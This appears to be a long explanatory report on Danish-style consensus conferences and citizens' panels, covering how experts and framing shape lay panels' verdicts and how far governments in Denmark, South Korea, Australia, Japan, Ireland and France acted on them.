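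The subject was already political. Denmark's right-of-centre government had promised "more environment for money" and cut environmental spending. It had also created an institute that relied on cost-benefit analysis, with the statistician Bjørn Lomborg as its director, which made some environmental scientists suspicious. Lomborg did not attend the conference, but one of the scientists there criticised his institute's reports and mentioned Lomborg's political views.

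Nine of the 19 experts were economists, seven of whom specialised in the environment. The others were three natural scientists, three political scientists, a politician, an environmental sociologist and representatives of the Ethical Council and a conservation group. The panel reached what Blok calls a "yes but" verdict, accepting environmental economics as a useful practical tool on certain conditions. It said economists should state their uncertainties publicly and work with experts from other fields, including sociology and medicine. Politicians should set the goals of environmental policy, and ethical questions "should not be left to economists".

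The sociologist was only one of 19, but she had a disproportionate influence on this report. It repeated parts of her testimony almost word for word, including her argument that surveys of what people would pay to protect nature treat them as consumers instead of citizens. She had worked with such surveys, so the economists could not easily dismiss her for not understanding their methods.

She also challenged the economists over the discount rate, which determines how much future costs and benefits count today. At an annual rate *r*, a cost that falls *t* years from now has a present value of

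$$\frac{\text{future cost}}{(1+r)^t}$$

At a discount rate of 3%, environmental damage of 1 million kroner in 100 years counts as about 52,000 kroner today. At 6%, it counts as about 2,900 kroner. The choice between two ordinary-looking rates can therefore decide whether preventing the damage seems worthwhile.

The sociologist proposed a rate of zero, which would count the damage in full and, as she knew, wreck the economists' method. When the economists argued against it, they revealed how much they disagreed with one another about the right rate. The panel's members didn't need to know which rate was correct to worry that someone could manipulate an analysis by choosing a convenient one, so their report noted the disagreement and asked for an agreed standard.

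The economists handled the panel badly. Several blamed the uncertainty in their results on gaps in natural science, and one argued that "a number is better than no number". At one point the moderator joked that the experts needed a consensus conference of their own. The coordinator told Blok that members lost some respect for the economists because they seemed unable to listen. Some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen.

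The sociologist may not have changed the panel's mind. Nobody recorded the members' private discussions, so Blok had to infer her influence from the text. The members may have already held similar views and borrowed her words because she had expressed them well. Her influence is easier to see on the discount rate, which lay people were unlikely to have raised without help.

The Board's framing of the question probably also mattered. Its staff wanted to avoid a debate for or against environmental economics, so they asked about the strengths and weaknesses of its tools. The briefing's opening paragraphs assumed that the field would become more influential. The panel was free to reject the field outright, but that would have looked naive, and Blok thinks this helps explain the qualified approval. He does not accuse the Board of bias.

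The need for consensus may be another part of the explanation. Blok notes that earlier consensus conferences had also ended in a "yes but". A text that every member has to accept is likely to include conditions, whatever assumptions are in the briefing.

### Who chooses the witnesses and the question?

The Danish organisers at least invited people who would disagree. At Britain's 1994 conference, according to Levidow, two members of the steering committee tried to keep representatives of "extreme" groups opposed to biotechnology off the list of experts. They failed, but the experts on the list were not treated equally. In the public sessions, the chairman tended to let supporters of the technology speak as experts on almost any aspect of it, while campaigners had to prove their expertise. Levidow takes this from Derrick Purdue, a critic of the conference, who thought the lay members had been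 treated so much like beginners that they deferred to experts even on subjects outside the experts' own fields.

In France in 1998, the steering committee chose only scientists to brief the panel and testify to it. The members still challenged what they heard about risks and benefits. They had less control over how their conclusions were used, because the parliamentary office that organised the conference turned them into its own policy advice. The panel wanted a citizens' commission to be part of the government's scientific advisory committee, but the office recommended keeping the two separate.

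The question organisers ask can matter more than which witnesses they choose. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* (2001) compared the French conference with a Swiss one held a month earlier, and concluded that how democratic such events are depends heavily on how organisers first frame the issue. The Swiss topic, "Electricity and Society", left open what kind of electricity to discuss, whereas the French organisers asked about genetic modification in farming and food.

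A German assessment of crops genetically modified to survive weedkiller, held in 1991 and 1992, shows how the scope of the questions and the volume of expert evidence can put some participants at a disadvantage. Its 50 or so participants came from industry, government and campaign groups, and were not a lay panel. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused. Critics therefore had to prove that the crops were dangerous, while supporters did not have to prove that they were useful. The environmental groups eventually withdrew, partly because they could not keep up with the long expert reports. One of their experts said he had never imagined "that you could destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people".

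Blok advises organisers to keep the framing as open as possible. Scheufele objects that this assumes an issue can be presented neutrally, which he considers impossible, and that interest groups will quickly supply a frame if the organisers don't. He would instead show people many competing frames. Their positions are closer than Scheufele suggests, because Blok also wanted members to be able to contest the framing, which is hard to do unless someone shows them an alternative.

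Organisers can steer a panel without meaning to. Castle (2006), in *The Balance Between Expertise and Authority in Citizen Engagement About New Biotechnology*, points out that researchers who inform the public about a technology also act, or seem to act, as authorities on it. For the 2008 forum, researchers at the organising centre at Arizona State University wrote the briefing, and two of the five experts worked at the same university. Two outside reviewers, one from the Danish Board, checked drafts for accuracy and balance.

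### When members cannot check the claims

A lay panel cannot repeat an experiment or audit a model, so its members have to decide whom to believe. They consider who employs an expert, what the expert has studied, and how the expert responds to questions. Blok regards this as a condition of the method and not a flaw in it. Some of these clues are good, since a company's scientist may well have a reason to play down a risk, but others are poor. The Danish economists were bad listeners but could still have been right about the discount rate.

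Members who hear only from experts who agree can do little except decide whether to trust them. Disagreement gives members a better basis for judgment, which is why Sclove wanted the experts questioned together. A rival specialist can point out an assumption that members would never have noticed. For this reason, Blok thinks consensus conferences are also valuable as "expert dissent conferences".

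A panel that hears one expert on each side cannot tell whether the field is evenly split or whether one of them holds a view almost nobody else shares. Organisers may make a settled question look open if they invite a lone dissenter, or hide a real dispute if they leave the dissenter out. To decide fairly how much disagreement to show, they need to know the field better than the panel does. This is especially difficult when specialists disagree about how divided they are, as they do over the risks of AI.

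Organisers have tried several ways to keep experts from steering participants. For Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops, they gave small discussion groups material that presented opposing views without naming the sources. This might have stopped people from deferring to a famous institution, but it also removed one of the few things they could have used to judge the claims. The debate's official evaluators questioned how meaningful the information was without its sources.

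A separate scientific review, carried out by experts as part of the same debate, asked campaign groups to suggest specialists who could represent their views, and the resulting panel held a wide range of opinion. In its report, the panel identified no specific risks from the crops but stressed the uncertainties and gaps in knowledge that future assessments would have to address. Those uncertainties are useful for lay people to know about, and a panel made up only of the technology's supporters might have given them less prominence.

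Blok recommends seeking experts who combine technical knowledge with an interest in the values behind it. In 2003 the speakers from the Ethical Council and the conservation group made moral objections that Blok thought were easy to dismiss as vague. The sociologist was more effective, as was a natural scientist who spoke about dangers nobody had yet thought to look for. The scientist had also defended the precautionary principle, which the panel's report featured prominently. Such experts are scarce, however, and a persuasive speaker fluent in both science and ethics could just as easily mislead a panel.

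The evidence for all these remedies comes from single cases that differed in topic, members and witnesses. A better test would draw several panels from the same pool of volunteers, give them the same question and change only the witnesses. If the verdicts changed with the witnesses, organisers would know how much their choice of witnesses affects the outcome.

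## How much did consensus conferences influence technology policy?

Denmark is the best place to look for an effect on policy, because people expected parliament to reply to the panels and the Danish Board of Technology was in regular contact with parliamentary committees. But according to Hendriks, even in Denmark members of parliament did not have to consider a panel's recommendations, although many people think they did.

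### Three Danish decisions

Goodin and Dryzek, relying on Sclove, report that the conferences of the late 1980s influenced three decisions by the Danish parliament. It limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned irradiating any food except dry spices.

They also concede that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive, because parliament might have done the same without them. This is hard to rule out because the Board looked for current issues on which attitudes were unsettled, and parliaments often legislate on such issues anyway. A Danish parliamentary committee was already dealing with the biotechnology programme in May 1987, the year of the first conference, so a decision about what to fund was coming whatever the panel wrote. The panel may have changed what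 parliament decided, but showing that would require knowing how members had meant to vote beforehand.

Parties, expert committees and interest groups also advise parliament. Hendriks points out that when they recommend the same thing as a panel, it is difficult to tell whose advice influenced the decision. A policy that shares an unusual detail with a panel's recommendations would be better evidence of the panel's influence than one that shares only their general caution. For example, the panel on irradiation would have a much stronger claim to influence if it had been the first to suggest an exception for dry spices, but Goodin and Dryzek do not say where the exception came from.

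Horst and Irwin are more sceptical. They quote the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who wrote in 2007 that Danish conferences had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions", but say it is very hard to find a recommendation that went directly into public policy. The two accounts are compatible, since a panel can influence a parliamentary debate without any of its recommendations becoming law. Horst and Irwin also accept that the Board's work as a whole may have had a wider influence.

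Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, asked members of parliament about the conferences' influence through a postal survey and in-depth interviews. According to Hendriks, he concluded that some conferences had led parliament to draw up or amend laws. She adds, citing Klüver of the Danish Board, that others had little or no direct effect. Politicians' accounts are useful evidence, but a member may credit a panel out of politeness, or forget that an argument first came from it.

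Joss also reported a poll of 1,000 Danes in which 17% had heard of the conferences and could name subjects they had covered. Only about 270 people had sat on a Danish panel by the end of 1999, so nearly everyone who knew about the conferences must have learned of them from the news, local debates or acquaintances. That is respectable publicity for an advisory body, but it does not show that the conferences improved public debate.

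Joss concluded that public participation helps representative institutions assess technology but should not replace their own assessment. He thought it was more likely to be effective where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. A likely reason is that a lay panel disbands after delivering its report, while unions, consumer groups and environmental campaigns can keep pressing politicians about it for years. Joss also worried that the format was rather rigid and that the public might come to see the conferences as another remote administrative institution.

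### Two later panels

There is less evidence that Danish conferences influenced policy after the early years. The panel on genetically modified food in March 1999 asked for strict regulation but not a ban. It also wanted more public money for research, so that the authorities who approved the products would know as much about them as the manufacturers did. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) has no information on whether any of this entered public policy.

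The 2003 panel on environmental economics gave the economists only qualified approval, and Parliament's group on environmental policy never discussed the panel's report. Blok suggested that the parties had already taken firm positions and that the government was committed to environmental economics before the panel met. The Board's project coordinator told him that this lack of interest was unusual and disappointing. Blok thought the conference might still have had some effect through press reports and among environmental professionals.

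The contrast with 1987 suggests that timing matters. The first panel met while parliament was still deciding what a new research programme should contain, whereas the 2003 panel asked for conditions on a policy that ministers had already adopted and were defending in public.

### How a panel can matter without deciding

Changes in the law are only one kind of influence. Goodin and Dryzek list eight ways in which a mini-public can affect politics.

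| Kind of influence | Example |
|---|---|
| Helping to make policy through a formal role | British Columbia's assembly, whose proposal went straight to a referendum |
| Giving advice that policymakers take up | The Danish decisions of the late 1980s |
| Informing public debate | Australia's 1999 conference on genetically modified food |
| Testing whether the public would accept a proposal | Britain's GM Nation debate of 2003 |
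| Making a disputed policy more legitimate | A citizens' jury on hospitals in Leicester in 2000 |
| Building confidence among members, or support for a cause | Members of British Columbia's assembly who joined the referendum debate |
| Overseeing officials | Neighbourhood policing meetings in Chicago |
| Resisting co-option, in which a government disarms its critics by involving them | A panel on logging at Clayoquot Sound in British Columbia |

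The last two rows are the weakest because neither case was a mini-public. Anyone could attend the Chicago meetings, and the logging panel consisted of scientists, other experts and representatives of indigenous peoples. Goodin and Dryzek also say they looked for successes, so their list shows what is possible but not how often it happens. They mention one deliberative poll, on British health policy, that some of its presenters could not remember two years later.

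The Leicester case, unlike the Danish ones, includes a written plan from before the panel met. The local health authority wanted one of the city's three hospitals to concentrate on planned care and had chosen Glenfield. That meant moving a heart unit and breast care services that public donations had largely paid for, and opponents collected 150,000 signatures. After four days of hearings, the jury agreed with the principle but chose a different hospital, and the authority accepted its choice. An administrator involved said they would not have got through without the jury. Still, the petition might have defeated the original plan on its own.

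A decision-maker can also rule out a panel's influence beforehand. In New South Wales, the state government paid for a citizens' jury on refundable deposits for drinks containers. According to Goodin and Dryzek, the drinks industry reportedly got the premier to promise that he would not introduce legislation, whatever the jury recommended.

### Companies that paid attention

Some of the clearest reactions came from businesses, which had no duty to respond. In 1992 a Danish panel objected to engineering animals to withstand the harsh conditions of existing farming, but approved of genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. Novo Nordisk, a large Danish biotechnology company, then reviewed its research strategy and decided to concentrate on work the public was more likely to accept, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe illnesses.

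Even representatives of Danish industry agreed that companies had benefited from this kind of criticism, because it let them foresee objections and improve a product early. This is fairly good evidence, since an industry body had little reason to exaggerate the value of panels that criticised its members. The panel's verdict was also useful because it distinguished between applications. A general statement of unease would not have shown Novo Nordisk which research to continue.

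Monsanto, the main commercial backer of genetically modified crops, changed its communications strategy as a result of Australia's conference of March 1999. Its representative treated the event as a public relations exercise and talked to the panel as if its members needed only instruction and reassurance. They responded with such hostility that he gave up his reserved seat on the floor of the chamber and sat in the balcony when they delivered their report. The company realised for the first time that it could lose the argument in public.

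The Australian panel recommended caution but did not ask for a ban or a moratorium. The conference attracted a great deal of media coverage, and legislators cited it in later debates. It had more effect on the wider debate, which had barely existed before, than on Monsanto. Goodin and Dryzek do not report that the company changed its products or research.

Companies can also use a panel to find out what customers will pay for. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity utilities commissioned deliberative polls on how to meet future demand. Support for saving energy rose sharply during the discussions, and participants were willing to pay more for renewable power. The utilities began to include renewable energy in their plans. In 1999 the state legislature required electricity retailers to obtain about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. Fishkin, who organised the polls,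 gives them much of the credit, but a National Renewable Energy Laboratory report quoted by Goodin and Dryzek says it would be disingenuous to credit the polls alone. Before the polls, advocates of renewable energy had long said customers would pay for it but could not prove it.

### GM Nation

Britain's public debate on genetically modified crops, GM Nation, is the hardest of these cases to judge. Some members of the government hoped it would produce public support for the crops. Ten small groups, which each met for two full days a fortnight apart, served as a cross-check on the open meetings. Neither the groups nor the meetings produced that support. The organisers reported general unease, little support for growing the crops commercially in the near future, and widespread mistrust of both government and multinational companies. They also found that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged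 more with the subject.

In its response, the government promised to take public concern seriously but kept its policy of judging each crop separately. It said existing regulation could deal with most of the objections, but it promised further action on labelling, choice for consumers and farmers, and growing modified and ordinary crops near each other.

Goodin and Dryzek nevertheless count the debate as a partial success. They admit that much of the government's reply restated existing policy, but argue that ministers had wanted to move policy in favour of the crops and failed, which would make preventing that change the debate's main achievement.

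Other pressures could have prevented it too. Marris and Joly (1999) report in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that by 1997 campaigners had already seriously damaged the market for modified food in France and elsewhere in Europe. Food manufacturers and distributors were promising customers not to use modified ingredients, even if regulators had approved them. If British farmers in 2003 doubted that anyone would buy the crops, ministers had good reason to hesitate, whatever the public said in the debate.

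The debate's official evaluators found widespread cynicism about whether the government would listen, and thought that ministers' words and actions at the time had undermined the exercise. Goodin and Dryzek warn that campaigners may treat a panel as the political system's last chance, and may feel justified in breaking the law if the government ignores a panel that agrees with them.

### Why the same method had different effects

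Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared consensus conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They examined who had set up each conference, how legitimate people considered it, and how it affected policy and public debate. They attributed the differences to the type of political system in each country.

| Country | Type of political system | How it used the conference |
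|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Actively inclusive: the state seeks out a wide range of views | To integrate citizens into policymaking |
| France | Exclusive: officials and their experts decide, with little outside access | To manage a political problem |
| United States | Passively inclusive: groups are free to lobby, but the state does not seek them out | To advocate a position |

Marris and Joly's account of the French conference shows what managing a problem meant in practice. In 1994 the company that later became Novartis applied through France to sell a genetically modified maize in the European Union. When member states' ministers voted in June 1996, only France supported it, while 13 countries opposed it and one abstained. The European Commission approved the maize anyway. The French government then allowed its import and sale but prohibited farmers from growing it, which pleased nobody.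 The chairman of the expert committee that had supported the maize resigned the next day.

A new coalition that included the Green party took office in 1997. That November it allowed farmers to grow the maize and, in the same press release, announced a public debate that would follow the Danish model. It promised not to approve any modified plants other than maize until the debate was over and scientific studies had shown that they posed no environmental risk. Campaign groups objected that the government was consulting people about a decision it had already taken.

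Marris and Joly argue that the conference gave the French government a legitimate way to delay while the European Commission and the United States were pressing it to let in more modified crops. Officials also expected the event to convince the Americans that French reluctance reflected public opinion and was not disguised trade protection. The conference therefore affected policy as soon as it was announced, before its panel had recommended anything.

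The organisers had to finish by July 1998, so they had six months for preparations that normally take about a year. The conference took place in June, while France was hosting the football World Cup.

In the United States, the organisers were usually outside government. Only five news items covered the country's first consensus conference, held in 1997 on telecommunications and democracy. Hendriks reports that its evaluators found little effect on policy, and that panel members supported holding more panels if the government listened and acted.

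Congress later gave the method some official recognition. The House of Representatives passed a bill on nanotechnology research that required consensus conferences as a way to consider public concerns. The Senate changed this to "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate", and that wording became law in 2003. Officials could arguably comply by holding only educational events, without asking a lay panel for advice.

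Dryzek and Tucker's explanation fits these cases, but three countries are too few to establish it. It also cannot explain why Danish panels seemed to have more effect in the 1980s than in 1999 or 2003, unless the Danish system had changed. A formal link to parliament is not enough to give a panel influence, since the French organisers worked for a parliamentary office.

Timing may account for part of the difference. Ten of the 19 consensus conferences held outside Denmark by the end of 1999 concerned genetically modified organisms in food and farming. Most took place after 1996, when farmers first grew genetically modified crops on a large scale. Marris and Joly conclude that governments were using lay panels to escape existing conflicts rather than to start an early debate about the technology. Hendriks found that conferences in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany had little effect because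 they came after the main decisions, or after the media had lost interest in the subject.

The two explanations, timing and the political system, overlap. A state that seldom consults the public is likely to convene a panel only when its usual methods have failed, and by then companies have invested and politicians have taken sides. Researchers would need to compare early and late panels within several countries to separate the two effects.

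Publicity does not explain the differences in influence well. Britain's 1994 conference produced 152 news items and Australia's produced 287, compared with the hundred or more press clippings typical of a Danish conference. Yet Hendriks found little evidence that either changed policy directly. Some of the coverage outside Denmark focused more on the novelty of consulting ordinary people than on their conclusions.

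### The end of the state Board

The Danish Board had nearly closed once before. In his New Year speech of 2002, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, prime minister of a newly elected right-wing government, attacked "state authorised arbiters of taste" and warned of a tyranny of experts. Three weeks later, the government published a list of committees it intended to close. The list included the Board, which surprised many people because the Board was best known for letting ordinary people question experts. Horst and Irwin see this as a weakness of Danish anti-elitism, since people who specialise in organising public debate can look like an elite themselves.

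The Board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin were writing, its most recent consensus conference was in 2005, as part of an externally funded European project, and it had no plans for another. The Board had therefore largely stopped using its most famous method several years before it lost its public status.

Participedia says the government dissolved the Board in 2011, while EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* gives 20 June 2012, the day a private foundation took over its work. The earlier date may refer to the decision and the later one to the transfer. The Social Democrats, who had voted to create the Board in 1985, were leading the government by the later date, so hostility from the right cannot fully explain the Board's dissolution.

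EPTA links the change to "block politics", the deep division between left and right in the Danish parliament over the previous decade. As the parties talked to each other less, they had less use for independent assessments, and requests for parliamentary hearings fell markedly. This explains why the Board had fewer defenders, but ministers did not give it as a reason for closing the Board. This pattern also suggests that the Board's influence had depended on politicians willing to negotiate across party lines.

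The foundation expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) in 2012 and had to earn it from projects for paying clients, including Danish municipalities, government agencies and the European Commission. It planned to focus more on decision-makers other than the Danish parliament, and drew up rules to limit clients' influence over the work they paid for. It also expected a parliamentary committee to appoint two members of its board of representatives, which would preserve a weaker form of its old link to parliament.

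The foundation still consults citizens, as in its 2026 project on an AI assistant. But because it depends on clients, it can hold a panel only on a subject that someone will pay for, whereas the old Board could take suggestions from the public and choose its own subjects.

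## What happened when governments promised to act on a citizens' panel?

Danish panels could expect only a reply from parliament. Some governments elsewhere have promised in advance to follow a panel's verdict or put it to voters. Outsiders can check whether governments kept such promises, and the check is most revealing when the government had not wanted the panel's conclusion.

| Panel | What the government had promised | What the panel decided | What happened |
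|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | A referendum on its proposal | A new voting system | A majority voted yes, but too few to pass it |
| Japan, 2012 | To consult the public | Growing support for ending nuclear power | A vague commitment, which the next government dropped |
| South Australia, 2016 | A formal answer | No storage of foreign nuclear waste | The premier gave up the plan seven months later |
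| Ireland, 2017 | A formal answer | Legal abortion | Voters agreed in 2018 |
| South Korea, 2017 | To follow the verdict | Finish two reactors | Building resumed |
| France, 2020 | To pass proposals on "without a filter" | 149 climate proposals | Partial adoption, often in a weaker form |
| Ireland, 2021 | A formal answer | Changes to the constitution on family and care | Voters rejected the government's versions in 2024 |

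### South Korea's half-built reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after pledging to phase out nuclear power. Two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, were already under construction near Busan. Participedia reports that people who opposed stopping the work pointed to the $1.4 billion already spent. The builder suspended construction for three months, at an expected cost of about 100 billion won ($88 million), while a government-appointed committee held a deliberative poll.

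The result was legally only a recommendation, but Aju Daily reports that Moon had promised to respect whatever the committee recommended. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) also says the government promised to follow the result.

The committee surveyed 20,000 people, and 5,981 were willing to take part. It drew 500 of these volunteers by lot, with quotas for sex, age and opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. Each side wrote a chapter of the 70-page briefing, and the two chapters appeared in the opposite order in a random half of the copies. Nuclear experts checked the numbers in these chapters but not the arguments. At a three-day forum in October, members met in groups of nine or ten. After each discussion, every group put one question to each side, and the two sides rebutted each other's answers.

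In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors. The organisers reported a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points, while the usual formula for a random sample of 471 people gives 4.4. With either margin, the majority is very unlikely to be due to chance in drawing the sample. About 130 members were undecided before the forum and about 13 afterwards. According to Kim and colleagues, who worked at a nuclear graduate school linked to the national electricity company, many had evidently come to support construction.

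The members were less enthusiastic about nuclear power in general. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, 53.2% wanted the country to rely on it less, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. Moon accepted both conclusions. *South Korean president accepts public decision*, also from World Nuclear News, reports that he ordered construction to resume, against his election pledge, and said the government would allow no other new reactors.

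No other government described here gave way so clearly to a panel. The verdict may also have suited Moon, since it let him drop an expensive pledge without conceding to his opponents. Some commentators thought that stopping work before the poll pressured members to vote against the reactors, but any such pressure failed. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the short time for discussion and the lack of attention to people living near the plant. Members also complained that an hour was too short for ten people, especially as they spent part of it agreeing on their questions.

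The decision on the two reactors lasted. Shin Kori 5, since renamed Saeul 3, achieved its first sustained chain reaction on 12 April 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Third unit at Korea's Saeul plant starts up*). The wish for less nuclear power shaped policy only until the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, scrapped the phase-out in 2022 (World Nuclear News, *Operating permit issued for South Korea's Saeul 3*). In June 2026 the state nuclear company chose sites for two more large reactors and a small one (World Nuclear News, *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build*, 2026). Moon could restart construction with one order, and every month of work then made it more expensive to stop again, whereas any new government could abandon a policy of building no reactors.

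### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia pursue a facility for storing other countries' most dangerous nuclear waste. The commission had estimated that the business could earn $100 billion more than it cost, according to an article reproduced in newDemocracy's *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this*.

The state government, led by Premier Jay Weatherill, began its consultation with a jury of 50 people, who identified the questions that mattered most. Staff then visited 120 places across the state. Finally, a second jury of more than 300 people met for six days and heard over 100 witnesses. About two thirds of its members said the state should not pursue the idea under any circumstances.

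Weatherill answered the jury in parliament nine days after receiving its report. His statement, in the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016), acknowledged the jury's clear opposition but cited a survey of 4,000 residents in which 43% supported pursuing a facility and 37% opposed it. He proposed a referendum and said that, if it passed, the local Aboriginal community could veto any facility on its land. He left policy unchanged for the time being but kept the option open. In June 2017 he declared the idea "dead" and said his party would not revive it if it won the next election, according to The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017).

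Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the survey and the jury. Jurors may have turned against the plan as they learned more. They distrusted the economic modelling behind it, which few survey respondents would have examined. Opponents of nuclear power may also have been more willing to give up six days to serve. A deliberative poll with a control group could have helped to separate these two effects.

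It is also unclear how much the jury contributed to the plan's defeat. The royal commission had said that such a facility needed support from both main parties, and the opposition Liberals withdrew theirs shortly before Weatherill's statement. The jury's report may have encouraged them, but they could also have seen an advantage in opposing the plan before the 2018 election.

### Japan after Fukushima

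After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan's government, led by the Democratic Party, promised a wide public dialogue on energy. In the summer of 2012 it asked people whether nuclear power should supply none, 15%, or 20% to 25% of the country's electricity in 2030. The government held public hearings, invited written comments and commissioned a deliberative poll. *Japan’s 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) reports that the government published the programme only three days before the debate began.

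The organisers surveyed 6,849 people, 285 of whom then came to a two-day forum. Among those 285, support for ending nuclear power by 2030 rose from 32.6% in the first survey to 41.1% after they read the briefing, and to 46.7% after the discussions, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50% on energy policy poll* (2012).

The people who attended the forum were somewhat more opposed to nuclear power to begin with. A slightly different count in *討論型世論調査の結果について* ("On the Results of the Deliberative Poll"), published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat in 2012, put initial support for the zero option at 28% in the full survey and 34% among those who later attended. But support among the participants then rose by about 13 points, more than twice the initial gap.

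Participants did not gain confidence in the specialists as they learned more. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) reports that they could find no authority they trusted to judge the main disputed points.

Before the debate, the environment minister had suggested 15% as a possible basis for policy, and many observers expected the government to choose it. In September a committee of the ruling party instead proposed measures that could allow Japan to end nuclear power "in the 2030s", which could mean as late as 2039. A former official in the prime minister's communications office told White that the 15% option would have won had it not been for the public debate and the street protests.

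White thinks the evidence supports this view, but that the poll deserves only part of the credit. Protesters gathered outside the prime minister's residence every Friday, and protest organisers estimated the crowd at up to 200,000. The government also received 89,124 written comments, nearly 90% of which favoured a phase-out. The poll carried particular weight because its participants were randomly selected and people saw its organisers as independent.

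The government then began to retreat. Industry, the United States and the region that stored much of Japan's used nuclear fuel all objected. On 19 September the cabinet agreed only to take the new strategy "into account" while reviewing its policies "with flexibility". *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* describes this decision as in line with the recommendation, but the cabinet's wording, which White quotes, committed the government to little.

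The Liberal Democratic Party won the election that December and started a new review. Officials submitted no documents from the public debate to that review. The party's cabinet formally abandoned the zero-nuclear goal on 11 April 2014, as The Japan Times' *Cabinet OKs new energy policy, kills no-nuclear goal* (2014) reports. Exit polls at the election had found that most voters still wanted a phase-out. However, other issues decided their votes, so the new government could drop the policy with little risk of losing votes.

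### When voters have the last word

A government can also commit itself to a referendum, as British Columbia's did when the legislature voted unanimously to set up an assembly on the voting system. According to Goodin and Dryzek, the assembly's 160 members held 50 public hearings, received 1,600 written submissions and spent six weekends in discussion. They voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives.

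The government required the proposal to win 60% of the referendum vote across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. In May 2005 it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the overall vote, so it failed. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%.

The same proposal would have become law under ordinary majority rule. There are good reasons to require broad support for any new voting system, regardless of the quality of the assembly's work. Goodin and Dryzek think the public found the recommendation more credible because it came from long discussions among a cross-section of citizens.

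Ireland's assembly on abortion received a weaker promise but had a greater effect. Parliament promised to consider the report by the assembly's 99 members, and the government promised to respond to each recommendation. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the constitutional ban unchanged, and 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason, within time limits. A parliamentary committee then studied the report, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%.

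The similarity between 64% and 66.4% is partly a coincidence, because the assembly and the voters answered different questions. The wording of the amendment is better evidence of a connection. The assembly had recommended replacing the ban with a clause that let parliament make laws on abortion, while the committee wanted to delete the ban without replacing it. The government chose the kind of clause the assembly had recommended, but it did so on legal advice, and opinion polls had shown support for some change before the assembly met.

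A later Irish assembly had less success. In 2021 it recommended that the constitution recognise families not based on marriage and replace a clause about women's "duties in the home" with one on care. It wanted to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. The government instead proposed that the state "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the amendment on families and 73.9% rejected the one on care.

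Those results don't show how voters would have responded to the assembly's own version of the care clause. Some opponents objected that the government's text was too weak, while others wanted no change. But nearly all the main parties supported both amendments, so the votes do show that a panel and most politicians can agree on a proposal and still misjudge the public.

### France's promise "without a filter"

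President Emmanuel Macron made the broadest promise, to France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate. He set it up after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron said he would send their proposals "without a filter" to parliament or a referendum, or enact them directly by regulation.

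The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He accepted the other 146, but his government and parliament then weakened many of them. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The 2021 climate law banned them only where the train took less than two and a half hours, which left most routes unaffected.

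Ministers said that more than 100 of the proposals were going ahead in whole or in part. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 15, or roughly 10%, as taken up in full. Both counts can be right, because only the first includes partial adoption. The lower count is more relevant to Macron's promise, which was to pass the proposals on unaltered. The members gave the government's response a grade of 3.3 out of 10.

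Macron would have found it harder to claim partial success if the French panel had answered a single question, as South Korea's did. A list of 149 proposals involves many ministries and industries, each with reasons to ask for changes, but the government can still point to many things it has done.

### Permanent panels in East Belgium and Paris

The German-speaking community of East Belgium, which has about 80,000 people and its own parliament, created a permanent system of citizens' panels in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lot from former panel members, can convene up to three citizens' assemblies a year and choose their subjects. Each assembly has 25 to 50 members.

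Parliament has to discuss the recommendations with the assembly. The responsible committee and minister must then say whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any they reject. The Council monitors the follow-up. The citizens can force politicians to discuss a subject and explain their decisions, but they cannot make parliament pass anything. This duty to respond is stronger than usual because the citizens choose the subject and the Council remains in place to check that politicians respond.

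The Paris Citizens' Assembly, created in 2021, has 100 members who serve for a year. They can help draft measures for the city council to vote on, and in July 2024 the council passed the first of these, on homelessness. Councillors can still reject or amend what the assembly sends them.

*Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) says that drafting measures together in this way produces more durable policy. It might, since councillors can raise objections before the vote, but the Paris assembly is too new for anyone to know. Claudia Chwalisz, who wrote the essay on Paris, founded DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies.

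OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 41 permanent arrangements of this kind in 2023, up from 22 in 2020. Most are local or regional, and this evidence does not show how they would handle a national decision with large sums of money at stake.

### Why "adopted" is hard to count

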